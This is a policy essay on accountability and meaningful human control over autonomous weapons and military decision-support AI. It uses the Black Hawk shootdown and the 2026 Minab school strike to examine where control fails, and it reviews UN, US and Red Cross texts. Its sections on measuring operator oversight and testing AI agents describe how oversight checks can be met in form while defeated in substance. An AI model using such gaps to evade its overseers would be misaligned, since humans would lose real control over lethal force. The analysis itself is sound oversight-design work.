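| "War torts" (a proposal) | The state | A serious violation of the laws of war, with no need for a guilty individual | States have not adopted it |

The gap in criminal law existed before autonomous weapons. A human pilot who bombs a bus after an honest mistake is not normally a war criminal. Autonomous weapons could make such cases more common, and they remove one person whose state of mind a court could examine. Software has no guilty mind, or *mens rea*, and Miller argues that it therefore cannot be criminally liable.

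Lawyers developed command responsibility for officers whose soldiers commit crimes, so it would have to be extended to cover drones. It seems a natural model because it covers superiors who "should have known" about the crimes. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites a proposal by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias to extend a form of commander liability to what autonomous weapons do. Under such a rule, a commander who ignored reports that a drone had attacked three buses could be liable if it attacked a fourth.

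A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so an injured party does not have to work out whether the officer, the programmer or the software contributed most. Rebecca Crootof's proposed "war torts" would build on this. They would be civil wrongs for which a state had to pay compensation when it seriously violated the laws of war. This would suit the families on the bus better than a criminal trial that could not convict anyone. It would do less to satisfy Sparrow, who wants particular people to answer for their reasons, and a rich state might come to treat compensation as a routine expense.

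Miller proposes adding criminal liability for military units whose members were jointly at fault, including those who failed to stop or report the others. Punishment could vary with each member's contribution, and commanders would usually receive heavier punishments than their subordinates. Once a court had established that the members were at fault, a measure of causal contribution might help it decide how much to punish each one.

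### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky would oppose using autonomous weapons without a person who could intervene in each attack, even if lawyers closed every gap in responsibility and the weapons obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do. Their reason is that the laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but do not oblige them to. An autonomous weapon would kill whenever the law allowed it, whereas a person might not.

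Shany and Shereshevsky take their main example from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell did not fire, partly because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky value the possibility that someone will decline to kill for whatever reason, including one that nobody could have foreseen. They do not rest their case on compassion alone, since soldiers also feel anger and cruelty.

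ResQu is an average, so it would hardly register this freedom, just as it hardly registers an operator's one vital veto in 10,000 cases. Programmers could instruct one weapon to spare anyone who is half-dressed, and another to spare one target in 10,000 at random. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that the first weapon is still following a script, and that the second is unpredictable but spares people without anyone having recognised them as fellow human beings.

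The difficulty is that preserving human choice could lead to more civilian deaths, since Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that the autonomous weapon would be more precise. In a hypothetical campaign, human crews wrongfully kill 30 civilians and choose to spare five enemy soldiers, while autonomous weapons would kill ten civilians and spare no soldiers. Keeping the human crews would save five soldiers, but 20 more civilians would die. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that preserving human choice has moral value even when it does not reduce suffering, but the civilians who would die for that value have no say.

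Decision-support software differs from autonomous weapons in that a person can still refuse to attack. Whether that freedom means much depends on what the person sees. In "Looking Back on the Spanish War", Orwell recalls not shooting an enemy soldier, partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. An officer approving names on a list may see nothing that would prompt a refusal.

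## Command, design and testing as forms of control

What an officer sees before approving a name on a list depends on the people who designed the screen and tested the software, and on the analysts who compiled the list. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of tracing, responsibility can extend back to these people. How much control they had depends partly on whether they learned the results of their decisions in time to change anything.

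An army can be treated as a set of feedback loops in which slower loops set limits for faster ones. Engineers decide what a weapon can do, commanders issue rules of engagement (orders on when soldiers may use force), and a pilot acts within the limits set by both. The delays in the table are approximate.

| Loop | Who acts | What feedback arrives | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers and the officials who buy the weapon | Test results and fault reports from units | Months to years |
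| Testing | Test crews and legal reviewers | How the weapon performs in the conditions they chose | Days to months |
| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders and their lawyers | Reports of incidents, near misses and complaints | Weeks to months |
| Mission planning | Analysts, planners and the officer who approves the target | New images and intelligence, results of earlier strikes | Hours to years |
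| Engagement | Pilots, operators and the weapon's own computer | Sensor readings and radio calls | Seconds to minutes |
| Review | Damage assessors and investigators | Images of the site, recordings and interviews | Days to months |

During any one attack the slow loops are open-loop, since nobody can redesign a missile in flight. A mistake in a slow loop also repeats until someone corrects it:

$$\text{wrongful attacks} = \text{attacks per day} \times \text{share made wrongful} \times \text{days until correction}$$

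Suppose a software fault makes 1% of attacks wrongful and a force carries out 50 attacks a day. The fault causes about two wrongful attacks if commanders hear of it and restrict the weapon within four days, but about 100 if the weapon stays in unrestricted use for the 200 days it takes to get new software.

Organisations often deal with such delays by letting lower levels decide, because feedback reaches those levels sooner. The lower levels may then change how they work without anyone above them noticing.

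### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method of accident analysis called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Her book *Engineering a Safer World* describes an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, such as "weapons must not hit friendly aircraft". Such a failure can happen even when every part works as its makers intended.

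An investigator begins with the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, then maps who controls whom, from the machinery up to headquarters or the legislature. Commands go down this structure and feedback comes up. At each level, the investigator asks whether a necessary command was missing, whether a command was unsafe, came at the wrong time or ended too soon, and whether people carried it out. The investigator then asks why any of these failures happened.

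Control often depends on the controller's model of the situation. A thermostat's model contains little more than the current temperature and the setting, whereas a fighter pilot's includes which aircraft are nearby and whose they are. Feedback keeps the model up to date, but it has to measure the right thing. Leveson cites a principle of systems theory that no control system "will perform better than its measuring channel". In several accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators ordered a valve to move and their display showed that it had, but the wiring registered only that the valve had received power.

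*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) reports that many industries, particularly aviation, use the systems approach. McCarthy's *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* applies STAMP to the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The best-known military example is older and involved no autonomous weapon.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurdish refugees, and an AWACS, a radar plane with a crew of controllers, was supposed to track every aircraft in the zone. Leveson, Allen and Storey reconstruct the accident in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

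The helicopters had entered the zone about an hour before the fighters and had reported to the AWACS. They then flew among mountains, where their radar returns faded, and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the controllers' screens. When the lead F-15 pilot reported a slow, low-flying aircraft, a controller replied that there was no radar contact there. After a second report, a controller saw something there but did not say it might be friendly.

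The lead pilot sent two kinds of electronic identification challenge. One got no correct reply, and the other got the correct reply for about a second and then nothing for four or five seconds. The lead pilot flew past, mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman radioed "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation. Each pilot then fired at one helicopter.

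| Level | Constraint | How control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Weapons must not hit friendly aircraft | Incompatible radios and mismatched identification codes |
| Pilots | Know who is in the zone and follow the rules before firing | A false picture of the traffic, a poor visual check and no request for approval |
| AWACS crew | Track all aircraft and prevent mistaken identity | Nobody warned the fighters, and controllers disagreed about who tracked helicopters |
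| Headquarters | Issue consistent orders and check that people follow them | Two versions of the daily orders, and flight details that never reached the F-15 pilots |

Some apparent pilot errors seem to stem from decisions made above the pilots. The Black Hawk crews were on the wrong radio frequency for the zone, but the operation's commander testified that this was a safety measure, because their radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming equipment. The F-15 pilots' list of aircraft types that required switching to an ordinary radio mode omitted Black Hawks, so the crews could not have talked to each other even on the same frequency.

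The helicopters were also sending the wrong identification code. For at least two years, the Army's copy of the daily orders had lacked the instruction to change codes inside the zone, although the Air Force's copy included it. Leveson calls this kind of failure "asynchronous evolution", in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not.

Feedback about these problems either went unheeded or misled people. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, but the pilots got compatible radios only afterward. The commander often flew as a passenger in the helicopters and had the impression that the AWACS was following them. He also flew F-16s, saw that F-16 pilots received the helicopter schedules, and assumed that everyone did. The F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules, which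 the F-15 squadron across the street had not done.

The operation had also gone more than three years without an accident, which was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shootdown each day, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of lasting 1,100 days without one.

The rules of engagement were a further safeguard. They were deliberately slow, requiring pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS and wait for a decision. The lead pilot did neither, and the fighters acted before their superiors could respond. They had no need to hurry, since a Hind poses almost no danger to an F-15 in flight.

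Leveson and colleagues fault the lead pilot for not making a second pass and the wingman for not admitting that he had not identified the helicopters. But they argue that punishing the two men would have left the next patrol with the same radios and the same contradictory orders. The F-15 pilots had also trained on photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground, without the extra fuel tanks that made these helicopters resemble Hinds. The remedies therefore include better training, consistent orders and someone whose job is to coordinate the Army with the Air Force.

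STAMP is not meant to determine blame, and an organisation could use it to spread blame so widely that nobody answers for anything. An official familiar with the investigations spoke of more than 130 mistakes. A hearing officer recommended no action against the task force's chief of staff, partly because he was new and had relied on experienced colonels. *Engineering a Safer World* says this gives the impression that nobody was in charge and everyone thought someone else was. Still, the method identifies who was responsible for enforcing each constraint. If nobody was, an inquiry can ask who should have assigned that responsibility.

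### Three proposals for control before the attack

Several researchers conclude that people should exercise most of their control before an attack starts. Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes "meaningful human certification" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She thinks control in the last moments is largely illusory. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and a pilot releasing a weapon is also flying the plane and watching for missiles.

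Cummings proposes two layers of certification. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. Manufacturers and the armed forces would certify, through rigorous tests against international standards, that the weapon identifies targets and responds to surprises better than people would in similar circumstances. Better software would change which weapons pass, but not the standard. In 2019 Cummings considered computer vision far too unreliable for moving targets, but thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met the standard for fixed, well-mapped ones. Cummings would also end the legal protection that shields American weapons makers from liability for battlefield accidents.

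A weapon could need many trials to show that it attacks the wrong object less often than human crews do. If crews make this mistake in 2% of realistic trials, the weapon needs 149 trials without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is lower, since $0.98^{149} \approx 0.05$. A weapon with a 1% error rate would have only about a 22% chance of completing 149 trials without a mistake, so it would probably need a longer test. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

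In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the word "control" because it suggests that someone manages a robot's every move. In the Australian doctrine they cite, command includes authority, responsibility and accountability, whereas control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do. They build on mission command, in which commanders state the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risk they will accept, and subordinates choose how to achieve that result. Commanders must also assign roles, set constraints and monitor what happens.

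Mission command relies on a shared understanding that is hard to give a machine. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a naval base who found a playground inside the target area would probably realise that the order was never meant to cover it. Software would have to both recognise the playground and treat it as a reason to stop. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

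*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), an earlier chapter with the same main title, draws on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they should receive if they become unable to decide. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. Those who sign it would first work with the system in development, exercises and simulation. A simulator could slow a cyber defence so that people could examine each decision, or speed up an undersea patrol so that they did not lose interest. The signatories would remain accountable for what they authorised.

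The medical analogy is limited because patients decide what happens to their own bodies, while the people whom a weapon may hit have not consented to its use. The directive can show that the people who wrote it deliberated, but it can't supply anyone's consent. Devitt presents the directive as a method and leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to be set in each case.

| Proposal | Who must act | What they must do |
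|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human certification | Senior decision-makers; manufacturers and armed forces | Certify each target and its conditions; prove that the weapon does better than people |
| Meaningful human command | Commanders | State the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, assign roles and monitor the results |
| Advance control directive | Officers with authority, advised by experts | Learn how the system behaves, decide its permitted actions in advance and answer for them |

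### Old information and conditional orders

The earlier people decide to attack, the less they know about what will be at the target when the weapon arrives. Suppose 2% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year. A year after someone checks the list, 98% of the entries are still correct, but after ten years without another check, only about 82% are. An early decision is also not final under the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel or suspend an attack if they discover a mistake.

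Cummings replies that a late decision is often worse. Planners can spend days or weeks on a fixed target, with help from analysts and lawyers, while a pilot has seconds. The planners' information is older, but they have more of it and more time to use it. Planning can still fail, as Cummings's own example shows. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps contributed to the error, and the review before the strike missed it. Cummings concludes from the case that control over fixed targets belongs in planning, where accountability is clear.

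A better reply is that people can make early orders conditional. The crew of a missile that nobody can recall gives a command $u = f(y_0)$, which depends only on what they know at launch. They could instead choose a rule $\pi$ in advance, so that the command becomes

$$u_t = \pi(y_t)$$

and depends on what someone or something observes at time $t$. "Strike this building" is a fixed command. "Strike this building only if an image from the past week still shows a barracks" is a rule. The rule helps only if somebody takes the picture and its authors thought of the right condition, and only if nobody waives it when they are in a hurry.

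### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that, within a week, early damage assessments had indicated that the United States was responsible. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the American government had still not directly accepted blame.

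Accounts agree that the intelligence on the school was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school building had once been part of a naval base, and that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures showed public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency data that reached Central Command, which was running the war, still labelled the building a military target.

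People had also raised warnings. Senator Tim Kaine's letter to the defence secretary (Kaine, 2026) cites public reports that an analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, lists the central failures as a missed analyst's note and systems that did not exchange data. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that senior officials passed over them for "expediency". These statements come from unnamed sources, not from published Pentagon findings.

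AI's role is much less clear. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. That describes the whole campaign and does not show that Maven selected the school. Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, while some of the reports O'Connor summarises include over-reliance on AI among the causes.

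Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and in July a defence official told CNN that the inquiry was continuing. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

### Which loop could have caught the error

Mission planning had the best chance of catching the outdated label. The building had been separate from the base for about ten years, and the analyst's warning came more than six years before the strike. To find the error, someone had to compare a current image with an old one. Semafor notes that without this comparison, reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the label. At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for fifty analysts. Kaine describes the lists as "preselected", so analysts could have done this work before the war.

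The strike therefore fits Cummings's view that the decision about a fixed target matters most, but it also shows that a certificate can go out of date. If each revalidation relied on the same old data, the label "revalidated" showed only that someone had renewed the entry, not that anyone had looked at the building. In this respect the label resembled the display at Three Mile Island. Accountability has also been less clear than Cummings expected, since nine months later the public had no official account of who approved what.

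Better testing could have revealed that the list was unreliable. If 2% of its entries were out of date, a random check of 149 entries would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one outdated entry. The check would probably have missed the school itself, but finding any outdated entry would have been a reason to check the rest.

Before the war, officers could have calmly agreed on a directive prohibiting strikes based on old images. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform already contained a weaker version of that rule, and people with the authority to proceed did so. Designers could have made the platform withhold any target with an expired image until a named officer had compared the images. The rules of engagement could have required anyone overriding an alert to record the reason. Neither safeguard would stop a commander determined to proceed, but investigators would know whom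 to question.

By the same account, the strike is a difficult case for meaningful human command, because commanders had authority and received warnings, and control may have failed in the command itself. Hepworth and colleagues could reply that commanders must also monitor and assess, and that these commanders neglected to do so.

The engagement loop was the least promising point of control. A crew can deliver a weapon exactly to its assigned coordinates and still hit a school. Published accounts do not establish whether anyone had a live view of the target or enough time to call off the strike.

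Review came too late for the children in Minab, but it could have protected people elsewhere. By O'Connor's figures, American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month, or about 3,000 a week, and the first damage assessments took a week. By early July, the military had not ordered the usual third stage, a wider review of the intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage and was slow because the failures went back years, but one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead together. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

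## What rules on human control would have to measure

Rules on human control, like alerts, achieve little if nobody can tell whether people are following them. CNN's sources say officials passed over alerts before the Minab strike. The main rules and proposals in late 2026 call for "judgment" or "control", but don't specify what to measure to find out whether a crew has it.

### What the texts require, and of whom

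The United States regulates its own forces through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not quantify what is appropriate. The directive binds the department, which can rewrite it. Lundgren and Wood were still citing the 2023 version's definition of an autonomous weapon in November 2026.

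States discuss these weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group spent three years on a possible new instrument. Its December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, spoke of "control and human judgment" when he presented the report the following week, according to the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

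The new word order may matter. Three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both nouns. Without it, a government could argue that "control" includes control by software. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

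Some governments also read the text narrowly. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye interprets the text as creating no new legal standards and not requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the later meeting that states should decide what form control takes.

The report is not legally binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the states parties from agreeing to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November, they instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

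Lundgren and Wood quote Britain's 2022 air power doctrine, which disclaims one kind of weapon instead of stating how much judgement people must exercise over it. The doctrine states that the United Kingdom has no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and does not intend to develop any.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants rules on targets as well as on human control. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These objects stay military, while a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon arrives.

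| Text | Operative phrase | Whom it binds | What an inspector would have to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The US Department of Defense | What operators know apart from the machine's output, how long they have to think, and whether they catch its mistakes |
| UN expert report (2026) | "control and human judgment" | Nobody | The same, and whether each response open to the operator takes effect in time |
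| British doctrine (2022) | "no intention of developing them" | Nobody outside Britain; a government can change it | What an aircraft could do without its operator, including after a software update |
| Red Cross proposal (2026) | "restricted to military objectives by nature" | Nobody | Which objects the software accepts as targets, and what it attacks in tests |

Older law still applies, including the duties under Additional Protocol I to review new weapons and take precautions in attack, though the United States and Türkiye have not joined that protocol.

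### Whom and what to inspect

The convention has no inspectorate, so an inspector would probably be one of an army's own testers, a military lawyer or a parliamentary auditor. The inspector would first have to decide what counts as part of the weapon. The expert report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the program that confirms it may differ from one attack to the next. So the inspector could not list all the components in advance.

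The inspector would also need to see the attack orders. Before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded an understanding about weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". The phrase covers a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of objects and the system decides which ones to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. Two identical drones could therefore destroy identical tanks, and the inspector could tell only from the orders whether people or the system had chosen the targets.

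People may also exercise control long before the attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a 2025 consultation in which in den Bosch asked whether the law always requires direct control during selection and engagement, or whether control beforehand can be enough. If it can, inspectors would have to examine the planners as closely as the operator, because timing only the operator would miss most of the relevant decisions.

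Some of the conditions in the group's draft are fairly easy to check. Human Rights Watch listed limits on time, area, type of target and number of engagements, a guarantee that only a human can change the mission's parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon. A flight log can show whether a drone stayed inside its area, and a change log can show who altered its targets. Testers can measure how long the weapon takes to respond to an order to stop.

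The draft also called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI system to an identified legal person and checking its legal authority each time it acts. For a weapon, such a register would show who had authorised an attack, but not whether that person understood what they were authorising. Finding that out still requires observing people at work.

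### Observing the operator

An inspector can check whether an operator has information independent of the machine by tracing each item on the screen back to its sensor or author. An operator who sees a video clip and a marked map has only one source if the software selected the clip and drew the marks from the same video.

The time available for a decision runs from when the operator can see the evidence to the last moment a refusal would still work. An inspector should report the shortest times as well as the average, because an average can hide very short ones. If 90 proposals allow two minutes each and ten that arrive together in a raid allow six seconds each, the average is 109 seconds, but the crew has almost no time to think during the raid.

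The console may offer more responses than the operator can use. If a new image takes four minutes to arrive and the operator must decide within one, the "request image" button doesn't help with that decision. The inspector should try every response under realistic conditions, including with the radio link jammed.

A log of recommendations and decisions is enough to count how often operators overrule the machine. Establishing how often they were right is much harder. Assessors may learn what a weapon hit after an attack, but when an operator refuses to attack a vehicle, it usually drives away and nobody finds out what it was.

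### Why a low rate of overruling is ambiguous

Suppose a crew refuses 10 of the 1,000 attacks that its software proposes in a month. This 1% refusal rate may mean that the software makes few mistakes, or that the crew approves nearly everything without checking.

Known false targets can separate the two explanations. In an exercise with weapons that cannot fire, testers mix 50 false targets, such as school buses labelled as rocket launchers, with genuine ones. The first crew rejects 45 of the 50 and the second rejects 5. If the crews behave the same way in the field, and all their refusals there were correct, dividing the refusals by the catch rate gives an estimate of how many wrongful attacks the software proposed:

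| | First crew | Second crew |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals refused in the field, of 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| False targets rejected in the exercise, of 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Estimated wrongful proposals in the field | 11 | 100 |
| Estimated wrongful attacks that went ahead | 1 | 90 |

If some of the refusals were mistakes, the estimates are too high. They are also imprecise, because a crew that rejects 45 of 50 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Even so, the estimates are good enough to tell these two crews apart.

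The exercise must also count refusals of genuine targets, since a crew that refused everything would catch all 50 false ones. Suppose the first crew also refuses 2% of genuine targets. In an exercise with 50 false and 450 genuine targets, it makes 45 correct refusals and 9 mistaken ones, so 83% of its refusals are right. In the field, where perhaps 10 proposals in 1,000 are wrongful, it makes 9 correct refusals and about 20 mistaken ones, so 31% are right. The crew is equally good in both places, but an inspector who looked only at the share of its refusals that were right would think it had become much worse.

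The main difficulty is making the test realistic. People tend to miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare, and a crew that knows it is being tested will look harder. Airports deal with this by having software add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of some bags during ordinary shifts. An army could spread false targets thinly through routine training, but if one in every 100 proposals were a false target, it would need 5,000 proposals to present 50 false targets. The false targets must also resemble mistakes the software makes, and testers can copy only the mistakes they know about.

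### Testing AI agents, and checking before purchase

A classifier produces one label at a time, so it is easy to insert a false one. An AI agent may choose its own sources, use other programs and delegate work to other agents before it offers a commander a plan. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which such agents scan intelligence and present commanders with options. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

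In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One assumption is that the system in use is the same one that testers examined. But an agent that remembers earlier work may behave differently a week after its test, even though nobody has updated it.

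They conclude that testers cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but may be able to support narrower ones as methods mature. Testers could measure whether an agent stays within a defined mission, whether each step is correct as well as the final answer, whether built-in limits hold while it runs, and how much its results vary between runs. That variation matters to a commander who sees only one run. If an agent would recommend striking a depot in seven runs out of ten, the commander would not know that it would advise against the strike in the other three.

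Richard and colleagues also want testing to continue in service, with evidence that expires and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. But their ten proposed claims are about the machine. They warn that an operator's presence does not prove oversight, and they leave the assessment of supervision to later work because it requires experiments on people. Such an assessment also requires a stable machine, since nobody can judge whether an operator relies too much on an agent without knowing how reliable the agent is.

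Armies could require some of this evidence before they buy. A notice from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, for a SIPRI event in March 2026 describes procurement as the stage when buyers specify how people and machines will interact and when legal reviews take place. The expert group's July draft, as ICRC summarised it, required testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. Cummings's certification would also compare the weapon with people. A purchase contract could add a test in which ordinary crews use the weapon, with false targets and a minimum decision time, early enough for the maker to change the design.

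### Should there be numerical thresholds?

People can meet a threshold, such as a minimum decision time, without achieving its purpose. If a rule required 60 seconds per decision, designers could lock the "approve" button for 60 seconds while the operator answered messages. If it required crews to overrule 2% of proposals, tired operators could refuse one in 50 at random. Combining several measures makes this harder. Random refusals would raise the overruling rate, but the crew would still approve nearly all the false targets in an exercise. An army could still choose easy false targets for its own exercise, so somebody outside the unit should choose them.

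The time people need to make a decision varies too much with conditions for one figure to fit every case. Thirty seconds may be ample for a ship's crew tracking a missile over open sea but useless to an officer judging what is inside a building. Rules could instead set figures for particular weapons and tasks, fixed before use and given an expiry date. Armed forces already set limits of this kind for a gun's range and a pilot's rest.

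Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. An enemy who knew that a crew needed 40 seconds per target could send targets every 20 seconds, and one who knew which false targets fooled the crew could imitate those targets. Governments could publish the method and keep the results secret, which would work for an army's own inspectors and perhaps for close allies but would do little to reassure a rival. Türkiye has already said on record that nothing in the expert report should require states to share source code or training data. Thresholds are therefore more likely to work within one country's forces than as terms of a treaty that 128 states could verify.

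The most serious objection is that a score cannot measure judgement. In an exercise, Orwell's decision not to fire would count as a missed target. A crew could score perfectly by learning to recognise the software's typical mistakes, without ever asking whether an attack was right.

The best reply is to treat thresholds as minimum conditions. The legal alcohol limit for drivers identifies some people who should not be on the road, though a sober driver can still be reckless. Similarly, an inspector needs no theory of judgement to conclude that an operator cannot correct the machine's individual mistakes if everything on the operator's screen comes from the software, or if a stop order takes ten seconds to work when the crew has five. A crew that passes may still judge badly. The minimum can also leave room for mercy, if the rules count refusals of lawful targets only to detect crews that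 refuse indiscriminately, and nobody punishes a soldier for a single refusal.
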